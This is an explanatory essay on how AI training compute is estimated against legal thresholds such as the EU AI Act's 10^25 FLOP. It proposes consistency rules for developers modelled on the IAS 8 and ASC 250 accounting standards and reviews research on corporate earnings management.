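# Accounting-style consistency rules for estimating AI training compute

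## How training compute is estimated and what is left to the developer's choice

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) Several laws place extra duties on the developer of any model whose training compute exceeds a set number of FLOP, called the compute threshold.

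Developers estimate training compute rather than measure it directly, and more than one method is defensible. If two methods give results on opposite sides of a regulatory threshold, the developer's choice of method can decide whether the duties apply. Company accounts have a similar weakness, since profit depends partly on managers' estimates. Accounting standards therefore include rules on using one method consistently, disclosing changes and correcting errors. Accounting-style consistency rules for training compute would apply the same approach to AI developers. How much they could achieve depends on how much freedom developers have now, which is more than one might expect from a precise-looking number like 10^25.

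### Why laws count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, gives four reasons for using training compute as a legal trigger. It correlates with what a model can do. Developers can estimate it before training starts and know it before release. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall on the developers with the most money. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which avoids setting a separate threshold for each.

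Training compute now correlates less closely with capability because developers also improve models by training them on text that other models wrote, or by letting them reason for longer when someone uses them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Erben and colleagues concede much of this but still regard it as the best measure available before release. Some of these techniques also make total training compute harder to count, because they add work that the standard formula leaves out.

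### The thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer who puts the model on the market, whom the Act calls the provider, must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A provider can contest the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, so a low estimate does not guarantee that a model avoids these requirements. A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

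The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, left the Act's 10^25 threshold unchanged, since it amends Articles 50 and 56 but not Article 51, which sets the threshold. Pressure to raise the threshold has grown. An internal Commission note listed a threshold review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. Erben and colleagues had recommended thresholds that pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines date from 18 July 2025, according to their official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of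 general-purpose AI models* (2025).

In the United States the threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", but prescribes no method for estimating them. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A federal reporting duty, also set at 10^26, lapsed when the executive order behind it was revoked.

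### Counting from the model

An architecture-based estimate starts from the model and its data. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In the forward pass, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all the computation in this pass is multiplying parameters by the numbers flowing through the network and adding up the products. Each parameter therefore requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters uses 2P FLOP per token.

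The backward pass works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. It needs two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the inputs to each layer, so that the calculation can continue into the layer before. The other finds how the error depends on the parameters themselves. Together they cost 4P. The total is 6P for every token, and over D training tokens:

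C ≈ 6 × P × D

One of the Commission's worked examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula is an approximation for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. It leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which the model compares a token with earlier ones, because that compute grows with the length of the text. A standard model with l layers of width w has about 12lw² parameters, so a forward pass takes about 24lw² operations per token. Attention over n tokens adds roughly 2lnw, so the ratio of omitted to counted operations is n/(12w). For a width of 12,000, the omission is about 6% for a text of 8,000 tokens and nearly 90% for one of 128,000.

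The Commission endorses the formula for "large" models, which it defines as those with far more parameters than a twelfth of the context length in tokens. Every current language model exceeds that threshold thousands of times over. The formula's derivation instead requires the model's width to be large relative to a twelfth of the context length, which is a much stricter condition, so the Commission seems to have confused width with parameter count in its footnote. A developer who trains heavily on long documents could therefore meet the Commission's definition and still leave out a good part of the training compute.

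### Counting from the machines

A hardware-based estimate starts from the computers:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, or the share of that peak the chips achieve in training. Chips never run at their peak for long, because they wait for data and each other.

Utilisation is the weakest input to the estimate. In another of the Commission's examples, the developer of an image model reported 200,000 chip-hours. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Assuming 45% instead would have given 0.97 × 10^23, just below the threshold.

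Measuring utilisation helps only if the measurement is independent of 6PD. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing 6PD by the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed in the same time. Putting that percentage into the hardware formula gives 6PD again, so the two estimates agree by construction. Readings from the chips' own counters avoid this circularity, though they can include operations that current guidance leaves out.

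### Model X

A hypothetical Model X has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 0.90 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer used 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 30 days. Utilisation over the whole period, measured from counters and not including excluded operations, was 45%. The hardware-based estimate is therefore 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. Model X is below the European threshold on the architecture-based estimate but above it on the hardware-based one. Both estimates are far below the American thresholds.

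Neither calculation contains an error. The difference of 0.27 × 10^25 comes from work that ran on the same cluster but is not included in 6PD. Some of the chips were generating synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training, and the developer kept this data private. Others were producing sample answers for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model tries a task many times and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. D counts only the tokens on which Model X trained, so 6PD leaves out the compute used to generate those tokens and to produce the attempts that the developer discarded.

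The 6PD estimate is too low because it omits generation, which needs only forward passes, at 2P FLOP per token. If Model X did all the generation, the gap corresponds to about 13 trillion tokens. A developer who counted those tokens could add 2P for each and also reach 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP from the architecture.

### Four kinds of choice

The developer's most visible choice is the estimation method. The Commission lets providers track chip usage or calculate from the architecture, "as appropriate to what is being estimated", so a developer may also use different methods for different stages of training. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, similarly calls for the approach to be "context dependent" in its 2024 *Issue Brief*. The Forum considers calculation from the architecture more precise and often preferable, but also accepts tracking chip usage, for instance as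 a first check on which models come near a threshold. This is sensible engineering advice, but it gives a regulator no basis for objecting when a developer picks the method that produces the lower estimate.

Even after the method is settled, the developer has some choice over the input values. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, so using the total for P in 6PD overstates the compute, and the developer has to decide which parameters count as active. D has to include repeated passes over the data. In one of the Commission's examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission correctly enters 10 trillion; using the dataset size alone would give an estimate 164 times too small. For hardware-based estimates, H and U have to refer to the same peak speed, because many chips have a higher peak for less precise arithmetic.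 The Commission and the Forum both count every operation equally whatever its precision, so developers can't discount less precise operations.

What to count is probably the largest source of disagreement, because the available texts address different things:

| Compute spent on | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | California Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | No separate rule | Counts |
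| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counts | No rule | No rule |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count | Does not count | No rule |
| Abandoned versions and failed experiments | Need not count if only the staff learned from them | Abandoned versions do not count | No rule |
| Training separate models that score answers | Need not count | No rule | No rule |

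The Commission's general principle is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but its exceptions leave developers some choice over what counts. Compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data are private. It need not count if the data are publicly accessible, because the Commission reasons that public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. The developer of Model X could therefore remove part of the 0.27 × 10^25 from the total by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model. A similar exception applies to distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older one. The compute that trained the older model need not count, but the compute that generated its private outputs does.

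The guidelines also give "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, while the systemic-risk test uses the cumulative total. The figure of 0.90 × 10^25 for Model X is fair under the narrower meaning but too low under the wider one, which applies to the 10^25 threshold.

The Forum counts models that have trained together, at least in part, as one model, but counts a chat model and a separately trained safety filter as two. If several variants of the same underlying model pass a threshold, the Forum says the developer should have to report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. It also lets developers ignore small operations as long as all their approximations together change the total by less than 5%. Model X's missing generation work is 23% of its hardware-based total,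 well above that limit, but the Forum does not say whether such work belongs in the total.

The date of the estimate matters because a plan and a finished run give different numbers. Both the European guidelines and the American laws cover expected as well as past computing use. The Commission's formula counts chips "used or expected to be used", and California's law covers a developer who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to the main training run, which means relying on a forecast. At full speed, Model X's cluster could have performed 2.59 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, so any assumed utilisation below 38.6% puts the planned run under the European threshold. A developer who assumed 38% in good faith would have forecast 0.98 × 10^25, but the utilisation measured later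 was 45%, above that cutoff.

### The 30% margin and "best judgement"

The European guidelines come closest to a rule for these estimates. Providers may use any method, as long as the estimate is, in their "best judgement", accurate within "an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The Commission also expects them to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. No technical standard adds detail. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

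The margin is a percentage of the reported figure. If C is the true value and R the reported one, C must lie between 0.7R and 1.3R. R can therefore be anywhere from C/1.3 to C/0.7, or from 23% below the true value to 43% above it. For Model X, with the hardware-based figure as the true value, this range is 0.90 to 1.67 × 10^25, and the 6PD result falls just inside it. An estimate can satisfy the margin and stay at or below the threshold for any model whose true training compute is no more than 1.3 × 10^25.

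Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. But the developer of Model X can leave it out entirely and still report a figure within the margin.

"Best judgement" bars a developer from reporting a figure that it believes to be wrong by more than 30%. If the generation work had come to 0.50 × 10^25, the true total would have been 1.40 × 10^25, and a report of 0.90 × 10^25 would have been too low by 56% of the reported figure. A developer who knew about that work could not report the lower number. The word "best" also suggests using the information at hand, so a provider with complete cluster logs could hardly ignore them and claim to be uncertain.

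The case is harder if the developer of Model X has done both calculations, believes 1.17 and reports 0.90. Read literally, the rule permits this, because the figure is within the margin and developers may use any method. The Commission has also said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, which gives providers some reason to rely on their wording. But the stated purpose of the margin is to allow for the difficulty of obtaining precise estimates, for example before training is complete, and this developer no longer has that difficulty. The Act also bases the presumption on the compute used in training, and guidelines that do not bind providers cannot raise a threshold set by legislation from 1.0 to 1.3. The stricter reading, under which the margin covers honest errors but not deliberate underreporting, therefore seems better. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can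 settle the question.

Even on that reading, a case against the developer would depend on what the developer knew. The annex on training compute does not require a second calculation, so a developer that calculates only 6PD may never produce a document showing the higher figure. The annex also does not require the developer to use the same method for its next model, or to explain why it changed methods.

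## What accounting standards require when a method or an estimate changes

Companies that publish accounts must keep their methods from year to year and explain any change, two requirements that the Commission's annex leaves out. Listed companies in the European Union and many other places follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules on changes are in *IAS 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*. Under IAS 8, a revised figure can come from a new policy, a new estimate or the correction of an error. The category determines whether the company must recalculate its past figures and how much it must explain.

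IAS 8 dates from 1978, according to IAS Plus' *IAS 8 — Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors*, a summary that still uses the standard's old title. The Board renamed the standard in 2024, when it moved several paragraphs into it from another standard, IAS 1. Both changes apply to a company once it adopts IFRS 18, which replaces IAS 1.

### Why figures need to be comparable

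Investors use accounts to choose between alternatives, such as keeping or selling a share. They can learn little from a profit of 10 million until they can compare it with last year's profit or a competitor's. The IASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) gives this reasoning. It guides the Board in writing standards and helps companies when no standard covers a transaction.

HKICPA's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2022), the Hong Kong edition of the framework, distinguishes between comparability, consistency and uniformity. Figures are comparable if readers can see from them how two or more things are alike and how they differ. Consistency helps achieve comparability and means using the same methods for the same items, either from year to year in one company or across companies in the same year.

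Uniformity can reduce comparability by making different things look alike. Suppose two haulage companies both spread the cost of their trucks over eight years, but one drives its trucks day and night and scraps them after four. Because both companies use the same method and number of years, their accounts don't show this difference.

The framework also ranks comparability below relevance and faithful representation. Calculating figures the same way every year does not make them useful if they misrepresent the business. A better method can therefore justify a temporary loss of comparability, which disclosure can partly offset.

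Accounts show at least one earlier year next to the current one. If a company changes its method between the two, their figures no longer measure the same thing unless it recalculates the earlier year's. Much of IAS 8 covers when a company must recalculate.

### Policies, estimates and errors

An accounting policy is a principle, convention or practice that a company applies when preparing its accounts. An accounting estimate is an amount of money in the accounts that the company cannot observe directly. The policy sets what the figure should represent, and the company estimates it using a measurement technique and inputs.

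For example, a company that buys a machine charges the cost against its profits over the years it uses the machine, and each year's charge is called depreciation. Spreading the cost over those years is the policy, the machine's expected life is an input, and the charge for the year is the accounting estimate.

A prior period error is an omission or misstatement in earlier accounts that arose because the company ignored or misused reliable information. The information must have been available when the company approved those accounts, and the company must have been reasonably able to obtain it. Arithmetical mistakes, misread facts and fraud all count. An estimate that turns out to be wrong is not an error if the company properly used the information it could have had at the time.

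### Changing a policy

Paragraph 13 requires a company to apply the same policy to similar transactions, unless another standard allows different policies for different categories. Under paragraph 14, the company may change a policy only if a standard requires it, or if the new policy gives information that is reliable and more relevant. The company first judges for itself whether a new policy meets the second condition, but it must publish its reasons, and an auditor reviews them.

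Some new practices do not count as changes. Under paragraph 16, a company may adopt a new policy for events that differ in substance from earlier ones, or that did not occur before or were too small to matter. For example, a retailer that starts letting out property needs a policy for rent and has no earlier practice to follow. The exception is necessary, but a company can avoid the test in paragraph 14 if it can present a transaction as new in substance.

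A company that voluntarily changes a policy must also apply the new one to past years, as if it had always used it (paragraph 19). It recalculates the figures for every earlier year shown in the accounts. The effect on still earlier years goes into the opening balance of equity, the owners' stake in the company (paragraph 22). If a new standard forces the change, the company first follows any transition rules in that standard.

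The Board once let companies use an easier treatment, putting the whole accumulated difference into the current year's profit and leaving the old figures unchanged. According to the Basis for Conclusions that accompanies *IAS 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, it abolished this option in 2003 because the current year's profit included amounts that belonged to other years, and the earlier figures stayed on a different basis from the new ones.

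Some commenters on the proposal objected that readers notice an entry in this year's profit more easily than a revision of old figures. The Board replied that the required disclosures would make the change prominent enough. That depends on people reading the notes, but the old option had a worse fault, since it left readers with a series of figures they could not compare.

Paragraph 29 requires a company that voluntarily changes an accounting policy to describe the change and explain why the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. The company must also state the amount of the adjustment to each affected line of the accounts, for the current year and each earlier year shown.

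A company can leave past figures unchanged only if recalculating them is "impracticable", meaning that it cannot do so after making every reasonable effort. For example, it may not have collected the necessary data at the time. The Board considered a looser exemption for "undue cost or effort" but rejected it as too subjective for companies to apply consistently.

The recalculation must not use hindsight. For example, a company correcting an old estimate of the sick pay it owed its staff must disregard a severe influenza season that came after it approved the original accounts. If the recalculation requires a significant estimate and nobody can separate what the company could have known at the time from what it learned later, the recalculation is impracticable.

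### Changing an estimate

Some rules on estimates apply before anything changes. Under paragraph 31A, a company must disclose the assumptions and other sources of uncertainty that carry a significant risk of a material adjustment to its assets or liabilities within the next financial year. (Information is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of investors and lenders.) Examples in paragraph 31E include how sensitive the figure is to the assumptions, the range of reasonably possible outcomes, and an explanation of any changes to past assumptions.

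In November 2025 the IASB added an example about a company whose plants may lose value because of climate policy. The company tests the plants' value and finds no loss to record, so the standard on such losses does not require it to disclose its assumptions. Paragraph 31A still requires the company to disclose them, because small changes in those assumptions could produce a material loss.

The Board expected these disclosures to cover relatively few items, and a company does not have to publish its budgets or forecasts.

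When an estimate changes, the company applies the new one only from that point on. Under paragraph 36, the effect goes into the profit of the current year, and of future years if the change affects them too. Past figures stay as they were, because a change of estimate normally follows from circumstances or information that did not exist earlier. Paragraph 39 requires the company to disclose the nature and amount of the change but, unlike paragraph 29, not the reasons for it.

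The boundary between policies and estimates therefore matters, and companies had trouble finding it, so the Board amended the standard in 2021 to make it clearer. Under paragraph 34A, a change in an input or measurement technique is a change of estimate unless it corrects an error. The Board added the paragraph partly to rule out reading a technique as a "practice", and so as a policy.

The Board's examples include two changes of estimate. In one, a company switches from valuing a building by the income it should produce to valuing it from market evidence. In the other, a company keeps its formula for valuing a debt to its employees but enters a different figure for how much its share price will fluctuate. Both are changes of estimate because each company is still trying to find the current market value, even though the first has replaced its whole method.

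A change in the measurement basis, such as from original cost to current value, is a change of policy. If it is hard to tell whether a company has changed what it is measuring or only how it measures it, the company treats the change as a change of estimate under paragraph 35.

The Board also kept the long-standing treatment, under the standard on inventories, of a company's choice of cost formula as an accounting policy. The formula applies to interchangeable goods bought at different prices, and the company can either assume that it sells the oldest first or use an average cost. Some commenters thought this choice could be an estimate, but the Board saw little benefit in reopening the question because companies rarely change the formula.

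A good argument for treating doubtful cases as estimates is that companies then do not rewrite past figures using knowledge they did not have at the time. But it also lets a company replace its calculation method without recalculating earlier figures and, under IAS 8 alone, without publishing its reasons. Other standards can set conditions for such a change. In the building example, the company could switch only because it had concluded that the new technique gave a more representative value.

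### Correcting an error

Under paragraphs 41 and 42, a company that discovers a material error in earlier accounts must correct the old figures in the first accounts it approves after the discovery. It must also describe the error and give the amount of the correction for each earlier year shown.

The Board illustrates this with a company called Beta, which had wrongly kept goods worth 6,500 in its year-end inventory after selling them. Beta reported a first-year profit of 14,000 after tax, when the correct figure was 9,450. Without a correction, the cost of those goods would have reduced the second year's profit instead, and profit would have appeared to fall by an eighth, to 12,250. With the correction, profit rises from 9,450 to 16,800. Total profit over the two years is the same either way.

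Companies need not correct immaterial errors, which could tempt managers to make small ones on purpose. But paragraph 8 prohibits a company from making even an immaterial departure from the standards, or leaving one uncorrected, to achieve a particular presentation of its results. Under paragraph 41, accounts that contain such intentional errors do not comply with the standards.

Paragraph 6D adds that a company cannot make up for an inappropriate policy by disclosing it, even if the note describes the policy accurately.

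Neither paragraph helps much when the standards permit several answers. A manager who picks the most flattering estimate from a reasonable range has arguably not broken any measurement rule, although estimates under the standards should be free from bias.

### One machine under each treatment

Suppose a company buys a machine for 600,000 and expects to use it for six years, after which it will be worth nothing. It spreads the cost evenly, so depreciation is 100,000 a year. After two years the machine's book value (its value in the accounts) is 400,000. If the company makes a change in Year 3, the accounting treatment depends on the kind of change.

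In the first case, the company learns from new maintenance data that the machine will last ten years in total. This is a change of estimate. The company spreads the remaining 400,000 over the remaining eight years and charges 50,000 a year. The charges for the first two years stay at 100,000 each.

In the second case, the machine will still last six years, but the company now expects to use it most heavily in the next two. It replaces the even charge with a declining one of 160,000, 120,000, 80,000 and 40,000. Under IAS 8, this is a change of estimate because the expected pattern of use is itself an estimate, though many accountants would call it a change of "depreciation policy". ICAEW, a British accountancy institute, points out that the depreciation method is also an estimate under the equivalent British standard.

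In the third case, the company finds an engineer's report that gave the asset a life of ten years. Staff had the report when they prepared the first accounts but overlooked it. This is an error, so the company recalculates. Depreciation should have been 60,000 a year, and the book value after two years should have been 480,000.

The fourth case needs a different history. Suppose that the company had been carrying the machine at current value, and that a valuer had put it at 600,000 at the end of Year 1, when its book value on the cost basis was 500,000. Depreciation in Year 2 was then a fifth of 600,000, or 120,000. In Year 3 the market for such machines dries up, and the company returns to original cost as the more relevant basis. This is a change of policy, so the company recalculates Year 2 as if it had always used cost. (A company that moves in the other direction, from cost to current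 value, does not restate its past figures, because paragraphs 17 and 18 make an exception for that change.)

The table shows depreciation and book value in thousands, before tax, as they appear in the accounts for Year 3. Figures in brackets are those the company first reported.

| Reason for the change | Treatment | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Book value after Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
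| New evidence of a ten-year life | Estimate | 100 | 100 | 50 | 400 |
| New pattern of use | Estimate | 100 | 100 | 160 | 400 |
| Overlooked report of a ten-year life | Error | 60 (100) | 60 (100) | 60 | 480 (400) |
| Return from current value to cost | Policy | 100 | 100 (120) | 100 | 400 (480) |

The machine lasts ten years in both the first and the third case, but the accounts differ. Correcting the error makes depreciation 60,000 in every year, so readers can compare the years. Changing the estimate makes profit rise by 50,000 between Year 2 and Year 3 although the business has not improved, and readers can learn why only from the note under paragraph 39.

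The right treatment depends on whether the company had, or should have had, the evidence in Year 1. The company is usually best placed to know this, but it also has a reason to prefer the change of estimate, which raises current profit by more and does not involve admitting a mistake.

### The American rules

American companies follow Topic 250 of the accounting code (ASC 250), whose text comes largely from *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2005). The Financial Accounting Standards Board, the American counterpart of the IASB, wrote that standard partly to bring American practice closer to IAS 8, and the basic treatments are the same. Companies apply new policies, which the American rules call principles, to past figures. They apply new estimates only from the date of the change, and they restate past figures to correct errors.

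The test for a voluntary change of principle is worded differently. A company is presumed to keep a principle once it has adopted it, so to change, it must justify the new one as "preferable" and explain why in its accounts. A listed company may also need a letter from its auditor agreeing that the new principle is preferable.

The FASB illustrates the disclosure with the example of a company that changes its assumption about which goods it sells first. For each line of the accounts, a table gives the original figure, the adjusted figure and the difference. The adjustment lowers the previous year's cost of goods sold from $1,000 to $940 and raises its net income from $540 to $576.

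In the same example, the company shares a tenth of its profits with its staff, and under the new principle their share for the previous year would have been 6 dollars higher. The company decides to pay them the difference. It records this consequence of the recalculation in the year of the change, when it made the payment, and not in the restated figures for earlier years.

American rules are stricter than IAS 8 when a company changes an estimate by changing its method. ASC 250 puts this in a separate category, a "change in estimate effected by a change in principle", and its standard example is a new depreciation method. The company applies the new method only to the future, as under IAS 8, but it must also show that the method is preferable and make the disclosures required for a change of principle. In the second machine case, the figures would be the same under both systems, but an American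 company would have to publish its reasons for switching to a declining charge.

Under the FASB's rules, a company can justify a new depreciation method only by showing that it better reflects how the company uses up the asset. Some commenters on the FASB's proposal wanted companies to be able to justify a new method by showing that it was more common in their industry, but the Board refused.

According to *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2025), a handbook from the accounting firm KPMG, a change can belong to the category if both the old and the new method involve estimation. If only the new method needs an estimate, KPMG treats the switch as a full change of principle, and the company has to recalculate its past figures.

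A new technique is not always a change of principle. Companies that pay employees in share options have to estimate their value, and can choose between several valuation models. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, do not regard a switch between models as a change of principle, so the company does not need an auditor's letter. But SEC staff do not expect companies to switch often, and they consider it appropriate to disclose the basis for a change.

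The SEC staff also consider the company's motive. If a company changes its model from period to period for the sole purpose of lowering the estimate, the result does not meet the objective of measuring fair value, even if each model would be acceptable by itself. The words "sole purpose" make the rule narrow, since a company that wants a lower figure can often find a technical reason for using the model that produces it.

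## How companies have behaved under these accounting rules

Accounting standards leave managers some choice, and researchers have studied for decades how managers use it. Using it to reach a desired profit figure is called earnings management. Managers can adjust the accounts, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay, or change the business itself, for example by postponing an advertising campaign. Both raise this year's profit, but accounting standards govern only the adjustments to the accounts.

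### Companies that just avoid a loss

If nobody managed earnings, about as many companies should report a tiny loss as a tiny profit. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, tested this by sorting companies into narrow bands of profit and comparing the number in each band with the average of the two adjacent bands. They found fewer small losses and more small profits than expected. They also found fewer slight decreases in profit from the previous year, and more slight increases, than expected.

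Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, explain why the pattern should appear only close to zero. A company that reports a profit gets better terms from lenders and suppliers, and this benefit is much the same however much the company had to stretch its earnings. The cost of stretching them grows with the amount, so only companies that are already close find it worthwhile. The developer of Model X is in a similar position because the model, at 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, is close enough to the European threshold for the choice of method to matter. A developer whose model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP could hardly get below the threshold by any defensible method.

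In *Earnings Management?*, Durtschi and Easton (2005) objected that the pattern can arise without manipulation. Researchers usually divide profit by market value to compare large and small companies, but investors value loss-making companies differently. Suppose one company earns 10 cents a share and its shares cost $25, while another loses 10 cents a share and its shares cost $8. Dividing earnings by share price gives +0.4% and −1.25%. With bands half a percentage point wide, the profit falls in the first band above zero and the loss in the third band below it, although both companies were 10 cents a share from breaking even. A database that leaves out more loss-making companies than profitable ones can have a similar effect. Durtschi and Easton concluded that the shape of the distribution is not in itself evidence of earnings management.

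Burgstahler and Chuk replied that Durtschi and Easton had made the gap disappear by using bands of the same dollar width for companies of every size. A fixed band gives nearly all the weight to the smallest companies. In Burgstahler and Chuk's data, which cover 1990 to 2009, the median company was worth $7.5 million in the smallest quarter and almost $2 billion in the largest. When they made the bands proportional to company size, without dividing profit by anything, they found a significant gap in the three larger quarters and an inconclusive result in the smallest.

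Later events also count against a purely statistical explanation. In July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States adopted the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made senior executives certify their company's accounts and tightened oversight of auditors. *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* (Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson, 2015) found that the gap at zero vanished soon afterwards and did not return. If the gap had come from how researchers scale and select their data, it should have continued, because those practices did not change in 2002.

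The gap did persist in quarterly accounts, according to *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025), which uses about 830,000 quarterly and 220,000 annual figures from 1980 to 2020. American companies' annual accounts need a full audit, while their quarterly accounts need only a limited review. The Act applies to both, so the difference suggests, but does not prove, that stricter rules worked mainly where auditors examined the figures in full. Quarterly figures also depend more on estimates, which could also explain the difference.

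### What finance executives say they would do

The distribution of profits cannot show how any one company reached its figure. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked executives directly, surveying finance executives at 401 companies, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewing 20 more. One question described a company about to miss its quarterly profit target and asked what the executive's own company might do within the accounting rules. About 300 executives answered it.

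| Action | Kind | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | Business | 79.9% | 11.2% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small loss of value | Business | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| Book revenue this quarter if either quarter is justified | Accounts | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Give customers incentives to buy sooner | Business | 39.1% | 40.8% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | Accounts | 27.9% | 50.5% |
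| Postpone an accounting charge | Accounts | 21.3% | 62.7% |
| Sell investments or assets at a gain | Business | 20.2% | 61.3% |
| Buy back shares | Business | 12.4% | 68.5% |
| Alter accounting assumptions | Accounts | 7.9% | 78.2% |

Executives were ten times as likely to accept a cut in useful spending as a change in accounting assumptions. They were also willing to give up profitable investments. Graham and colleagues described a project that would return 16% when the company's capital cost 12%. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still exactly meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the project would make it miss them by ten cents a share.

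One finance chief explained the preference by saying that auditors can second-guess accounting policies but cannot easily challenge ordinary business decisions. Another feared that a regulator might later treat even a proper accounting choice as manipulation.

The small number for accounting assumptions may be unreliable. Only 10.4% of the executives approached took part, and many filled in the form at a conference in November 2003, soon after the scandals. Graham and colleagues point out that executives may also find it easier to admit to cutting a budget than to adjusting the accounts. Several executives who were confident about their own accounts thought other companies were less careful.

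*Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013), a later survey of 169 finance chiefs of listed companies, gives a less flattering picture. Of those surveyed, 99.4% believed that at least some companies manage their earnings. They estimated that about one in five companies intentionally misrepresent their profit, as Havelock reported in *IR Magazine*. They also ranked consistent reporting choices among the top two things that make reported profits trustworthy. Finance chiefs therefore seem to think the consistency rules that constrain them are worth having, even if many suspect others of evading the rules' purpose.

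### From the accounts to the business

If stricter accounting rules push managers towards changing the business, the change should be visible after 2002. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) looked for it in the accounts of 8,157 American companies from 1987 to 2005, a total of 87,217 company-years.

Cohen and colleagues could not observe manipulation directly, so they estimated it. Part of a company's profit consists of accruals, which are amounts recorded before or after the cash moves, such as unpaid bills. For each industry and year, they calculated the accruals expected from a company's sales growth and equipment, and attributed the rest to managers' discretion. They looked for manipulation of operations in the same way, comparing each company's production costs, cash flow and discretionary spending with the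 normal levels for its sales. Unusually high production can be a sign of manipulation because it spreads a factory's fixed costs over more goods, and the share assigned to unsold goods stays out of this year's expenses.

The absolute size of discretionary accruals grew by about 0.3% of a company's assets each year. It was 2.7% of assets above this trend in 2000 and 2001, when the scandals broke, and 1.5% below it from 2002. Signs that companies were managing earnings through their operations increased after 2002. Abnormal production costs were 3.2% of assets above their trend, and abnormal spending on advertising, research and administration was 1.1% below. Cash flow is harder to interpret because cutting spending raises it and overproduction lowers it.

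Cohen and colleagues also examined the companies with the strongest motive to manage their earnings. Among those that just avoided a loss, discretionary accruals fell from 7.3% of assets before the Act to 5.2% after it. Among those that just matched or beat the previous year's profit, they fell from 4.8% to 2.9%.

The estimates are rough. Average discretionary accruals came to 11% of assets, which is too much to be deliberate adjustment. When Cohen and colleagues read the accounts of 12 companies with very high values, more than half had large write-offs or restructuring charges, and the others had mergers or fast growth in inventory and unpaid bills. They also did not attribute the change to the Act alone, because publicity, prosecutions and more watchful auditors came at the same time.

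Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis with later years added and had mixed success replicating it. They supported many of the conclusions, but found that the two opposite trends depended partly on how they set up the analysis, and that companies' tendency to use one form of manipulation in place of the other weakened after the Act. They warn against assuming that the two forms are substitutes.

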